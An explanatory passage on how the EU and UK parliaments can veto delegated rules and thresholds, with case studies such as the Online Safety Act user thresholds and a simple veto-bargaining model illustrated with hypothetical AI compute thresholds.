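The Parliament can object only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, vote to do so. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against. If 120 members are absent and the others vote 350 to 250 for an objection, it falls 11 votes short and the threshold takes effect, even though the objection would have passed under ordinary voting rules.

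If *V* members vote for or against, supporters need a share of 361/*V*. The required share rises quickly as turnout falls.

| Members voting for or against | Share who must support the objection |
|---|---|
| 720 | 50.1% |
| 660 | 54.7% |
| 600 | 60.2% |
| 540 | 66.9% |
| 480 | 75.2% |

If 360 members were absent, an objection could not pass even if everyone else voted for it. Its supporters therefore have to persuade members to attend as well as to vote in favour, a burden the Commission's defenders don't share. A political group that is embarrassed by a threshold can abstain, which helps the threshold survive without the group having to defend it.

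The US House vote against California's standard for ships in port would have failed under this rule, because only 216 members supported it, two short of a majority of the House's 435 seats.

The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter version applies, which requires at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Eight governments can therefore prevent an objection by not supporting it, and fewer can do so if they represent more than 35 percent of the population.

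### Faster procedures and revocation

To let a delegated act take effect quickly, the Parliament and the Council can both tell the Commission that they will not object. The act can then enter into force before the review period ends, but the two institutions give up their remaining time for scrutiny. The Parliament used this early non-objection procedure for 36 delegated acts between 2019 and 2024, according to its activity report *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. This was partly because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but also because the Commission adopted many acts late. Members then had to clear the late acts through three layers of decision-making under great time pressure.

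The parent law can also provide an urgency procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to health or safety. The act then takes effect immediately and stays in force while Parliament and the Council review it. If either objects, the Commission must repeal the act at once. A factory might therefore have to install new equipment to meet an urgent emission limit before finding out whether the limit would last.

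Either chamber can go further than objecting and revoke the delegated power itself, by the same majority. It should warn the other chamber and the Commission at least a month before deciding. Revocation normally takes effect the day after the decision is published, but it doesn't cancel delegated acts already in force. So if the Parliament dislikes a threshold the Commission has just set, revoking the power after the review period would leave the threshold in place and prevent the Commission from correcting it. The chambers would have to pass a new law to change it.

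A time limit on the delegation is a milder form of control. The law can grant the power for a fixed period, which often renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. The Commission has to report on the power at least nine months before the period ends. In the European Parliament's *Adapting a number of legal acts to Articles 290 and 291 TFEU* (2019), members supported five-year periods for a large group of older laws. Fixed periods give legislators a regular occasion to ask whether the Commission should still be setting a threshold, even if they accept its latest number.

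### Several powers in one act

The Commission may use several delegated powers in a single act, and it has many such powers. According to figures in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017), 270 laws adopted between 2010 and April 2017 delegated power in 1,487 paragraphs, an average of between five and six per law.

A delegated act might raise an emission limit, update the list of approved measuring instruments and give small firms longer to submit their reports. A member who opposes only the higher limit must accept or reject all three changes. The Commission therefore has some reason to put a contested threshold in the same act as popular provisions.

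In its 2019 position, adopted by 531 votes to 29, the Parliament complained that bundling powers that were not closely linked prevented it from giving a view on each one. According to Parltrack, a committee had earlier proposed that the Commission "shall not bundle multiple empowerments in a single delegated act".

The 2016 agreement is more permissive. Unless the law provides otherwise, the Commission may combine powers from the same law if it gives objective reasons based on a substantive link between them. An objection must then identify the power to which it relates. The Commission therefore knows what to fix, but the objection still blocks the other provisions, because under the standard clauses the whole act can enter into force only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

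Combining some provisions in one act is sensible. If an emission limit took effect but the method for measuring it was rejected, companies might be unable to tell whether they comply. The same reasoning would not justify adding longer reporting deadlines. Combining provisions is also risky for the Commission, because an objection to one provision blocks the entire act.

### When the Parliament has no veto

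The Parliament can make a binding objection only if the law calls for a delegated act. Under Article 291 of the treaty, a law can instead provide for an implementing act, which is meant to ensure that everyone applies the law uniformly. Committees of national officials oversee these acts. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 115* (2025), the Parliament can adopt a resolution stating that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law and ask the Commission to withdraw it, but the Commission doesn't have to comply. Between 2019 and 2024, the Parliament adopted 50 resolutions finding that implementing measures went too far, many more than its binding objections to delegated acts since 2009.

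This makes the choice between delegated and implementing acts a contest for power. The European Parliament's activity report describes repeated negotiations in which the Parliament wanted delegated acts while the Council and the Commission preferred implementing acts. In talks on a law about farm and construction machinery on public roads, the Parliament did not secure delegated acts for the technical requirements until the final meeting. In other cases, the Parliament and the Council could not agree on either type and wrote the details into the law itself. Whether members ever get to vote on a threshold may therefore depend on a deal made years before anyone proposes it.

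Some older laws still use another method, the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which gave the Parliament its first veto over Commission measures in 2006. *The European Parliament and the Future of Comitology after Lisbon* (Kaeding and Hardacre, 2011) compares it with the current system. The Commission first submits a draft to a committee of national officials. If the committee approves it, the Parliament and the Council each have up to three months to oppose it. If the committee does not approve it, the draft goes to the Council first and reaches the Parliament only if the Council has not rejected it.

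Under this older procedure, the chambers can oppose a draft on three grounds:

- it exceeds the powers that the law gave the Commission;
- it is incompatible with the law's aim or content;
- it breaches subsidiarity or proportionality, the principles that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough, and should do no more than necessary.

A member can oppose a delegated act simply because they think its emission limit is too weak. That reason is not valid for measures that can be opposed only on specific legal grounds, such as incompatibility with the law they implement. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a member could often argue that a weak limit is incompatible with a law whose aim was clean air.

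### How often the chambers object

From the start of the system to July 2024, the Parliament received 1,713 delegated acts and stopped 16 of them, just under 1 percent, by objecting. The number it receives has grown each term, from 166 in the term that ended in 2014 to 646 in the next and 901 in the 2019–2024 term. In that last term it completed only 415 ordinary laws. The full Parliament also voted down 15 objections that term, so members contested more acts than the Parliament stopped.

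Kaeding tracked 545 delegated acts submitted up to April 2017. Members of the Parliament tried to stop 33 of them. Sixteen attempts failed in committee, 11 failed in the full Parliament and six succeeded. The successful attempts included objections to a definition of engineered nanomaterials and to rules on cadmium in lighting. The Council objected to two acts. One concerned access to a restricted signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments disputed definitions and wanted more freedom to organize their own authorities.

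The Council did not object more often than the Parliament, although Kaeding had expected it to because the 28 governments of the time should agree more easily than hundreds of members. Eight cases are too few to say much about the difference. A government mainly watches for harm to its own country, so the Commission can usually avoid conflict by not provoking too many governments at once.

The Parliament's record with the older scrutiny procedure is similar. By July 2024, it had opposed 19 of the nearly 2,000 measures received since 2007, or about 1 percent. Kaeding and Stack had earlier found that formal vetoes were rare under both systems. Removing the three legal grounds and putting the Parliament on an equal footing with the Council seems to have changed the overall rate very little.

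In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for limiting delegated and implementing acts to the technical aspects needed to apply a law. The European Commission (2026) replied in July that it had reviewed the acts due that year and given 30 percent of them lower priority. It also agreed that laws should delegate no more power than necessary. Fewer acts would give members more time to examine each one, but postponing an update to a threshold leaves an outdated number in force.

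### Why objections are rare

In Kaeding's data, nobody in the Parliament attempted to object to about 94 percent of the acts. The chambers may usually agree with the Commission, since national experts see the drafts, the parent law limits what the Commission can do, and few people hold strong views on the subjects of many acts. But the lack of objections is weak evidence of agreement, because a member may also stay silent after missing a problem or getting a concession in private.

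Kaeding gives more weight to concessions. The Commission adopts delegated acts all the time and has less democratic legitimacy than the Parliament, so it has good reason to avoid public defeats. The Parliament's economic committee takes advantage of this by publicly discussing, about once a month, one or two delegated acts that the political groups have selected, sometimes before the Commission has adopted them.

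EU agencies draft financial standards and consult the public on them, and the Commission must go back to the agencies if it wants to make substantial changes. During this exchange, members can also press for their own changes, using what companies and other groups said in the consultation. The possibility of an objection strengthens their position.

Two disputes under the older procedure, on animal testing and on seatbelts for children in aircraft, show how such a bargain works. Parliamentary committees drafted objections to the Commission's measures but withdrew them before voting, after the Commission indicated it would make the changes they wanted in a later revision. Kaeding and Hardacre describe the result as a de facto right of amendment. The Parliament cannot formally change 80 tons to 60, but it may be able to get the Commission to do so by threatening to reject the measure.

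Objections would also be rare if members lacked the time and staff to pursue them, but Parliament would then have much less influence. Under the standard periods, members have at most four months to understand a technical act, find allies and win a vote. They have few staff for this work, and Kaeding expects objections to come mainly from members who have a strong interest in the subject and help from outside groups that have followed it for years. If so, a threshold that harms an organized industry is more likely to attract attention than one that harms scattered consumers.

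It is less clear how far this makes the Parliament dependent on lobbyists. In 2011, Kaeding and Hardacre thought experience with the older procedure had not borne out that fear. By 2017, Kaeding described the Parliament's work on financial standards as essentially passing on stakeholders' views. Stakeholders may have expertise that members lack, but they also have money at stake.

High voting thresholds can directly explain at most 11 of the 27 unsuccessful attempts in Kaeding's data. Those 11 failed in the full Parliament, but the totals do not show how many had more votes for than against. The other 16 ended in committee, where a simple majority would have been enough. The indirect effect could be larger, because members who doubt they can find 361 votes may never propose an objection.

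The similar rates under the two procedures suggest that the three legal grounds had not been holding the Parliament back. But both procedures had short deadlines and required high majorities, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of those obstacles from those of genuine agreement or private concessions. To do that, researchers would need to compare the Commission's early drafts with its final acts and find out who asked for each change. Kaeding could count the vetoes but not the concessions because some of the relevant negotiations are private.

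## The UK's negative and affirmative procedures

In the UK, the Act that delegates a threshold, known as the parent Act, also sets how Parliament can check it. The parent Act lets a minister make statutory instruments, the usual form of UK delegated legislation, and names the procedure each must follow. Members who dislike a threshold therefore have to use the procedure an earlier Parliament chose. Matthew England (2024) of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, found in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* that ministers had used powers from 221 Acts in six months, the oldest from 1939.

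### The procedures

| Procedure | When the minister can sign the instrument | If Parliament does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Before laying it before Parliament | It stands |
| Draft negative (rare) | After 40 days | The minister can sign it |
| Affirmative | After Parliament approves a draft | It does not become law |
| Made affirmative | Before laying it before Parliament | It lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days |
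| Enhanced affirmative | After consultation on a proposal, then approval of a draft | It does not become law |

Under the negative procedure, the minister normally signs the instrument and then lays it before both Houses. Either House can annul it within 40 days by passing a motion known as a prayer, and the government must then revoke it. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. By convention, ministers try to lay a negative instrument at least 21 days before it takes effect. A factory might therefore have to meet a new emission limit from the fourth week, even though Parliament could still annul it in the sixth.

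After the 40 days, members can only propose that the government revoke the instrument. The legal effect of such a motion is untested, according to *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022).

Under the affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft before Parliament and cannot sign it until both Houses approve it. If the instrument is about taxes or public spending, only the Commons must approve it. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* estimates that about a quarter of instruments use this procedure and three quarters use the negative one. In England's count for 2023–24, about 30 percent were draft affirmative and roughly 60 percent were negative.

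The "made affirmative" procedure is for emergencies. The minister signs the rule and it can take effect at once, but unlike a negative instrument, it ends unless Parliament approves it. People may have to obey the rule for weeks before any elected member votes on it. Ministers used this procedure for coronavirus lockdowns.

Some Acts also require ministers to consult on a proposal or show it to parliamentary committees before laying a final draft. These enhanced procedures give members a chance to change a threshold while the minister is still willing to revise it. A Hansard Society study found 16 variations in scrutiny procedures, many of them only slightly different. The Lords Constitution Committee asked the government to stop inventing new ones. The Law Society of Scotland warned the committee that Parliament delegates for speed, which heavy scrutiny undermines.

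Other Acts require approval only the first time a minister uses a power. Under such an Act, both Houses would have to approve an initial compute threshold of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. A later increase to 10²⁷ would stand unless either House annulled it, even if it exempted most of the companies the law had covered. Ministers can already use the negative procedure to update laws inherited from the EU in response to scientific or technological change.

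Neither House can amend an instrument, with few exceptions. One exception is the Census Act 1920, under which MPs considered an amendment to a census order in 1975.

### The government's control of the Commons

A government with a Commons majority can expect to win a vote on an instrument. It can also usually prevent a vote on a negative instrument, because it controls the Commons timetable. Any MP can table a motion to annul, but the government decides whether and when MPs debate it, and whether they do so in the main chamber or a committee.

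Between December 2019 and March 2023, MPs tabled motions against 28 negative instruments and debated 11 of them, according to Fowler (2023), *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*. Vangimalla and West found that five of the eight debates in the first session took place after the 40-day period for annulling an instrument had ended. A motion from the Leader of the Opposition is much more likely to be debated than one from any other MP.

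Fowler describes two instruments that MPs did not debate before the period for annulling them ended in early March 2023. The first imposed controls on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and 20 Conservative and Democratic Unionist MPs signed a motion against it. The second blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition, and 52 MPs from five parties signed the motion against that instrument, including 42 of the Scottish National Party's 45 MPs.

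MPs had held an emergency debate on the decision to block the Scottish bill, but they did not vote on annulling the instrument. The Lords debated the Northern Ireland instrument for almost two hours. Both motions would probably have failed in the Commons, given the government's majority, but ministers avoided defending the text and MPs avoided recording a position on it.

When a negative instrument is debated, it is often in a committee and on a motion that members have "considered" it. As Fowler points out, an MP who wants to vote against the instrument must therefore vote that they have not considered it. The instrument stands even if the government loses the vote.

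The affirmative procedure guarantees a vote but not a long debate. Most drafts go to a temporary committee of 16 to 18 MPs. The party whips in effect choose the members, who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. The committee debates the draft for up to 90 minutes, and the full House later votes on it without further debate. In the 2019–21 session, the median Commons debate on affirmative instruments lasted 20 minutes, and 37 debates lasted ten minutes or less.

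Debates on negative instruments lasted a median of 70 minutes. Vangimalla and West suggest that members scrutinise instruments more seriously when they choose to debate them. The comparison with affirmative instruments exaggerates the difference, because only the most disputed negative instruments are debated. Still, an Act that requires approval for every minor update may take up time that MPs would rather spend on a contested threshold elsewhere.

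### What the committees examine

Committees examine thresholds before, during and after this process, but each has a limited role. While a bill is before Parliament, the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reports on whether it gives ministers too much power or provides too weak a procedure for scrutinising how they use it. Members have their best chance of securing a vote on later thresholds at this stage.

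After a minister lays an instrument, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks whether it is within the minister's powers and properly drafted. The committee does not judge the policy. Its checks can also come late. In 2016 it found a drafting error in housing regulations two weeks after they took effect.

The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines policy. It can draw an instrument to the House's attention if, for example, the government has explained it badly or it seems unlikely to achieve its aim. In its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), it singled out three instruments, including draft rules for a database of private rented homes. The Commons has no equivalent committee. If a minister set an emission limit at 80 tons, the joint committee could confirm that the parent Act allowed it, and the Lords committee could ask for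 the evidence behind it. But no body of MPs would have the regular job of asking why the limit was not 60 tons.

### The Lords and the tax credits vote

The House of Lords has the same legal power as the Commons to reject most instruments and is better placed to use it. No party normally has a majority there, and the government has less control over the House's timetable, so peers can usually get a debate. But peers are unelected, and most accept that they should reject an instrument only in exceptional circumstances.

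Peers can instead pass a motion of regret, which has no equivalent in the Commons. It lets them criticize a threshold without blocking the instrument that sets it or overruling elected MPs.

The Lords went further in 2015, over draft regulations on tax credits, a benefit for working families and others on low incomes. The credits began to shrink once annual income passed £6,420, and the regulations would have lowered that threshold to £3,850. The Lords voted to put off considering them until the government had commissioned an independent analysis and drawn up a scheme to protect the people who would lose money. The government delayed the cuts and then abandoned them.

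Opponents of the vote thought the Lords had broken the conventions that the Commons decides on public money and that the Lords does not block laws promised in the governing party's manifesto. Whether either convention applied was disputed because the measure was a statutory instrument, not a bill.

The government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative Leader of the Lords, to review the matter. His December 2015 report recommended a new procedure that would let the Lords ask the Commons to reconsider an instrument, but let the Commons insist on it in a second vote. Parliament did not enact the procedure.

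The Constitution Committee thought the Strathclyde Review had addressed the wrong question by concentrating on the balance between the two Houses, when the larger problem was Parliament's weak control over ministers. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee wanted the Lords to keep its veto for exceptional cases. In 2018 the Constitution Committee added that defeating an instrument need not be momentous, because ministers can return with a revised one. A revision can address objections to a number, but it helps less if members object to regulating the subject at all.

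### How often Parliament rejects an instrument

The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections (11 by the Commons and five by the Lords) among more than 169,000 instruments between 1950 and 2014. With the tax credits vote, which was strictly a postponement, the total is 17 in more than 170,000, or about one in 10,000.

That figure makes rejection look somewhat rarer than it is, because it counts many instruments that Parliament could not veto. Ministers made 3,000 to 3,500 instruments in a typical year before 2015, but only about 1,200 were subject to parliamentary scrutiny. If that share was similar throughout the period, Parliament rejected about one in 4,000 of the instruments it could have stopped. The European Parliament's rejection rate for delegated acts, just under 1 percent, is still dozens of times higher.

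The Commons last annulled an instrument on October 24, 1979, according to a written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The instrument would have ended the maximum retail price for paraffin. MPs agreed to the Opposition's motion without a counted vote.

Sources differ on when the Commons last refused to approve an affirmative instrument. The Institute for Government says 1978, when MPs voted down a draft scheme for dock labor. The written answer also lists the refusal of a draft order for the Central Railway in July 1996. MPs voted on that order under a special provision for major transport projects, and the answer's list includes some documents that were not strictly statutory instruments. The two dates are therefore probably compatible, since 1978 could be the last refusal of an ordinary affirmative instrument even if the railway order counts as a later refusal.

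Six of the 17 Commons rejections on the same list were not government defeats, because the government sought them through its own motions. In 1969 ministers asked MPs to vote down four orders on constituency boundaries, and in 1975 they moved to annul two instruments, including one on vehicle lighting.

The Lords last annulled a negative instrument in 2000. The Institute for Government counts the 2015 vote as the last time the House failed to approve an affirmative one. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine unsuccessful motions against draft affirmative instruments. One, in July 2025, was against regulations that let foreign state-owned investors hold up to 15 percent of a British newspaper. In February 2026 the Lords rejected another such motion, on protest regulations, by 295 to 62, according to Church in Parliament, a website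 that records bishops' votes.

Ministers withdraw instruments more often than Parliament rejects them. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they withdrew seven of the 459 they had laid, and laid six of those seven again. Some of the withdrawals may have been concessions to critics, but others may only have corrected mistakes.

### User numbers under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 puts extra duties on "Category 1" services, such as giving adults the option to filter out users who have not verified their identity. The Secretary of State sets the thresholds for this category, including how large a service must be, subject to the affirmative procedure. The Act required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to research how content spreads and advise on those thresholds.

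Ofcom gave its advice in February 2024. It recommended covering any service that met either of two conditions:

- it has more than 34 million UK users, about half the population, and uses a content recommender system, meaning software that influences which posts people see;
- it has more than 7 million UK users, about a tenth of the population, uses such a system, and lets users forward or share posts.

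A site with 10 million users and a recommender system would be too small to meet the first condition, but it would meet the second if it added a share button.

Ofcom's research supported the choice of features better than it supported the exact user numbers. Ofcom found that recommendation and sharing features help content spread and that a larger audience increases the effect, but this alone does not explain why a threshold should be 7 million users rather than 5 or 10 million. Ofcom described the numbers as a regulatory judgment. It estimated that they would cover 12 to 16 services and thought this struck the right balance.

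Johnson (2025) describes ministers' doubts about the thresholds in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, the High Court's judgment on them. The Conservative Secretary of State worried that they would cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and would miss small, dangerous sites. After Labour won the 2024 election, the new ministers considered ways to exclude unintended cases, including Wikipedia. Officials warned that changing the definitions without more research could create loopholes, and Ofcom doubted it had the power to do that research before the first regulations were in force. Baroness Jones, a minister, agreed "reluctantly" to follow the advice. The government laid Ofcom's numbers before Parliament in December 2024.

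A Commons committee debated the draft regulations on February 4, 2025, according to Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). Kirsty Blackman, of the Scottish National Party, asked whether ministers had set the threshold at 34 million users because Reddit had about 35 million. Another MP pointed out that the count was a six-month average, so a platform near the threshold might remove some accounts to get below it. Blackman and Jeremy Wright, a former attorney general, gave two of the most detailed criticisms, but neither could vote because they were not members of the committee. Labour held 11 of the committee's 17 seats, and the committee agreed that it had considered the draft.

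The main dispute was about small sites that promote suicide or hatred. While the Act was going through Parliament, Baroness Morgan had persuaded the Lords to change one word, so that a threshold could depend on user numbers "or" features instead of both. The government of the day accepted the change as a way to reach small, high-risk services. Critics said that Ofcom and the new ministers had ignored the change.

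Ministers gave different reasons for leaving out small, risky sites. In the Commons, Feryal Clark said the Secretary of State did not have the power to include them, because the Act required him to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Wright replied that having to consider something does not make it the only criterion. In the Lords, Baroness Jones said the government had looked for a workable condition that would cover these sites and had not found one. She also feared accidentally including hundreds of harmless services. Her explanation is more convincing, since the Act let ministers depart from Ofcom's advice if they published their reasons, and it makes the government responsible for leaving the sites out.

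On February 24 the Lords voted by 86 to 55 for an amendment regretting the thresholds and calling on the government to withdraw them. UK Parliament's record of the vote (2025) shows that 50 of the 86 were Liberal Democrats and 53 of the 55 opponents were Labour. Three Labour peers voted against their own government. But the amendment had no legal force, and the House still approved the regulations. They took effect three days later with Ofcom's numbers unchanged.

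Lord Stevenson, one of the three, thought the argument had come too late. The previous government had promised to share draft instruments under the Act with committees of both Houses, where possible, before formally laying them. Stevenson complained in the Lords debate that the committees had received three days' notice (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The promise could have worked like an enhanced procedure, letting members argue about small sites while the text could still change, but it was not in the Act and members could not enforce it.

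### Wikimedia's court challenge

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the thresholds in court. Wikipedia has about 26 million UK users a month, well above the lower user threshold. Its volunteer moderators use a feed of new pages that software sorts and filters, which could count as a content recommender system on a broad reading. Wikipedia does not push posts to readers as a social network does. Wikimedia said that if the rules applied, it might have to cut its UK audience by about three quarters or remove important features.

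Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the challenge in August 2025. He accepted that the thresholds might cover some services where content does not spread virally and miss others where it does. But ministers and Ofcom had known this, and nobody had offered a fully worked-out alternative. Probably fewer than 20 services were involved, so a regulator could have judged each one individually, but Parliament had told ministers to set general conditions.

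Approval by both Houses did not protect the thresholds from judicial review. Johnson treated the approval, Ofcom's research and the months of work by officials as reasons to be cautious before calling the thresholds irrational. It is doubtful how much weight the approval deserved, since several peers had raised the Wikipedia problem and the House of Lords had called for the regulations' withdrawal in the same debate in which it approved them.

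The ruling left Wikipedia some protection. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1, and Johnson said Wikimedia could challenge that decision. If the duties made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate, ministers might have to change the thresholds or exempt the site.

### Nitrous oxide

Ministers rejected expert advice on nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the government can add a substance to the list of controlled drugs if it first consults the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and both Houses approve a draft order. The list is a delegated threshold, though not a numerical one, because it determines whether carrying a substance may be a crime.

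In March 2023 the council advised against adding nitrous oxide. It thought the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm and that control would burden legitimate users, such as hospitals and caterers. The government went ahead, partly because it wanted to reduce antisocial behavior. Both Houses approved the order, and in November 2023 it became an offense to possess the gas in order to inhale it for its effects, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

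Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament approved one threshold that followed the experts' advice and another that contradicted it. Members may have had good reasons both times. The council had the expertise to establish how harmful the gas was, but not to decide how much weight to give people's complaints about its use in parks and streets. A vote in Parliament is a reasonable way to settle that second question, provided members know what the evidence doesn't cover. The duty to consult helped here, since the council's published advice let members see the disagreement before they voted.

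### Proposals for reform

The Hansard Society proposes that parent Acts should no longer set the procedure for instruments. Instead, a joint committee with specialist staff would sort them. Those that needed no further scrutiny would go through, and the rest would need Parliament's active approval. New permanent committees of MPs, each covering a group of government departments, would question ministers and hear from outsiders. MPs would then debate motions that they could amend, instead of just agreeing that they had considered an instrument. Urgent rules would have a separate procedure.

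This would help MPs find the few thresholds that deserve a long debate. A routine update to a measuring method could pass quickly, while a new emission limit that doubled the number of regulated factories would get a hearing, even if a 1970s Act provided only for the negative procedure. The government's majority would still usually decide the final vote, so the main gain would be that ministers had to explain their numbers to MPs who had time to study them.

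Ministers have been wary of giving Parliament more control over the text of instruments. David Lidington, a senior Conservative minister, told the Constitution Committee that letting members amend instruments would be a very big change. In October 2026 the Lords scrutiny committee still reported on instruments and drew them to the House's attention, but had no general power to decide which procedure they followed.

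Parliament has tried sorting on a smaller scale. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, a committee in each House could recommend the affirmative procedure for certain instruments that ministers wanted to make under the negative procedure. By mid-November 2018, the Commons committee had recommended this for 11 of 68 proposals and the Lords committee for six of 61, with considerable overlap. Ministers had accepted every recommendation they had answered. A 2023 Act on inherited EU law includes a similar system, but by May 2024 it had produced only one recommendation. Ministers can reject recommendations under both Acts, whereas the Hansard Society would leave the decision to Parliament.

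## How the rules of a veto affect the threshold that is proposed

Legislatures in the US, the EU and the UK reject very few rules, but a rule-maker that expects a hostile vote may change its threshold before proposing it. How much it has to change the threshold depends on who could stop the rule and how many votes they would need. Political scientists have a simple model for calculating this.

### The basic model

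*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out an early model in which an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept it or keep a fixed fallback. The same reasoning applies to a delegated threshold. Suppose each actor has a preferred threshold and likes other values less the further they are from it. The rule-maker knows everyone's preferences and proposes one number. If the legislature rejects it, the existing threshold (the status quo) remains.

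The members who prefer the lowest thresholds object most to a proposal to raise the threshold. If votes for a veto are counted upward from the member with the lowest preferred threshold, the pivotal voter is the member who supplies the last vote needed. If this member prefers the proposal to the status quo, so does everyone who prefers a higher threshold, and the veto fails.

Let *q* be the status quo, *i* the pivotal voter's preferred threshold and *x* the proposal, and suppose *i* is above *q*. Any proposal between *q* and *i* improves matters for the pivotal voter. A proposal above *i* is higher than this member wants, but still acceptable if it is no further from *i* than *q* is:

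*x* − *i* ≤ *i* − *q*, so *x* ≤ 2*i* − *q*.

The rule-maker proposes its own ideal threshold if that is within the limit, and otherwise proposes the limit. If *i* is at or below *q*, no increase survives a veto. By the same reasoning in reverse, a proposal to lower the threshold survives if the new threshold is at least 2*i* − *q*.

If the rule-maker proposes a threshold at the limit of what the pivotal voter will accept, the new threshold is as far from the one that voter prefers as the old one was, so the voter gains nothing. The veto only prevents that voter from ending up worse off. If members could amend the proposal by majority vote, they would settle on the threshold that the middle member prefers.

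Nobody in this model ever votes a proposal down, because the rule-maker never makes one that would fail. One would therefore expect few rejections whether the veto is powerful or useless.

### One proposal under three voting rules

In this hypothetical example, thresholds are written as exponents of ten, so 25 means 10²⁵ FLOP. The status quo is 25. The rule-maker wants 27, which would exempt all but the largest models.

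Suppose a single chamber can veto by simple majority, and its middle member prefers a threshold of 10²⁵·⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the current threshold is 10²⁵, the highest exponent the rule-maker can propose without a veto is 2 × 25.5 − 25 = 26. The rule-maker wanted to raise the threshold a hundredfold but can raise it only tenfold.

The European Parliament needs 361 votes for an objection, regardless of attendance. If 10 percent of its 720 members are absent, 648 vote, and opponents of the threshold need 55.7 percent of them. A simple majority of those voting would be 325, so opponents need 36 more votes from members who object less to a higher threshold. Suppose the 361st member prefers a threshold of 25.7. The highest possible threshold is then 26.4, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the absentees are spread evenly across the range of preferences, this is two and a half times as high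 as it would be with full attendance.

The Commission's threshold must also be acceptable to the Council. Suppose the government whose vote would complete a qualified majority prefers 26, so the Council would accept anything up to 27. Either institution can object, so the lower limit applies and the Commission still gets only 26.4.

In the US, a President who supports the agency will veto a joint resolution of disapproval, and opponents then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If members are ordered from the lowest preferred threshold to the highest, the pivotal voter is the 67th senator or the 290th representative. If that member prefers 26, the limit is 27 and the agency gets exactly what it wants. Either house can block the override, so the higher of the two houses' limits applies.

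If a new president dislikes the rule, simple majorities are enough to veto it. If the middle member of each house prefers a limit of 25.5, the limit falls back to 26.

Under the one-house veto that *Chadha* ended, the President's support would not have helped the agency, and the limit would have been 26 throughout.

The more votes a veto requires, the more freedom the rule-maker has to raise or lower the threshold. For example, an agency with the President's protection could lower it and regulate many more models than most members of Congress want.

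### Party loyalty, effort and silence

A British minister usually faces a Commons majority from the same party. Suppose the pivotal backbencher prefers 25.5, like the middle member in the first example, but would suffer for defeating the government. If that harm is equivalent to 1 unit on the threshold scale, the backbencher rebels only when the proposal is more than 1 unit further from 25.5 than the status quo is. This raises the limit from 26 to 27, so the minister gets their ideal threshold. The House of Lords could in principle hold the minister to 26, but peers rarely use their veto.

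Other drawbacks of a veto also raise the highest threshold that can survive. If the rule-maker puts the threshold in an instrument with provisions that members want, a veto means losing those provisions too. Organizing a veto also takes effort. If avoiding that effort is worth 0.3 to the pivotal voter and party loyalty plays no part, a threshold of up to 26.3 survives.

If silence blocks the rule, as under the UK's affirmative procedure, supporters of the change have to make the effort to approve it. The pivotal voter will do so only if they gain at least 0.3 from the new threshold, so the limit becomes 26 − 0.3 = 25.7. The highest threshold that survives is only a quarter of what it was, although nobody's preferred threshold has changed.

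If voting took no effort, the default would make no difference in a single chamber that decides by simple majority. British ministers are close to that position because they control the Commons timetable and can easily arrange a vote.

The table compares the three systems, leaving out the effort of voting.

| Procedure | Whose vote decides | Highest threshold that survives | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
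| EU: objection by the Parliament, 10 percent absent | The 361st member, at 25.7 | 26.4 | New threshold takes effect |
| US: President supports the agency | The member who completes two-thirds, at 26 | 27 | New threshold takes effect |
| US: new president opposes the rule | The middle member, at 25.5 | 26 | New threshold stays |
| UK: negative procedure | A government backbencher at 25.5, with loyalty worth 1 | 27 | New threshold stays |
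| UK: affirmative procedure | The same backbencher | 27 | Old threshold stays |

On paper, the UK has by far the strongest veto, since a simple majority in one House is enough. But in this example, it restrains the rule-maker no more than the American veto does when the President supports the agency.

### When legislators know less than the rule-maker

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what each threshold would do. Legislators often don't, which is one reason they delegate. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) studied this uncertainty inside Congress in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* to explain why a chamber would give up its right to amend a committee's bill.

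In their model, the effect of a bill depends partly on a fact that the committee can discover only by paying for research. If the chamber can amend freely, it can use the committee's bill to infer some of what the committee has learned, then rewrite the bill to suit itself. The committee foresees this, so it has less reason to do the research or be open about the results. If the chamber can only vote yes or no, the committee keeps some of the benefit of knowing more. The chamber may therefore prefer a slightly biased bill based on good information to one it can amend freely but knows less about.

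An agency deciding on a compute threshold is in a similar position. It might spend a year testing whether models just above 10²⁵ FLOP can do anything dangerous. If it expected legislators to replace its number with their own, it would have less to gain from the tests. This is an argument for letting legislatures only accept or reject a threshold, but it assumes that the agency and the legislature want roughly similar things. If the agency is close to the industry and most legislators are not, the legislators may do better to amend its proposal than to trust it. Agencies also have other reasons to do research, such as the possibility of having to defend the threshold in court.

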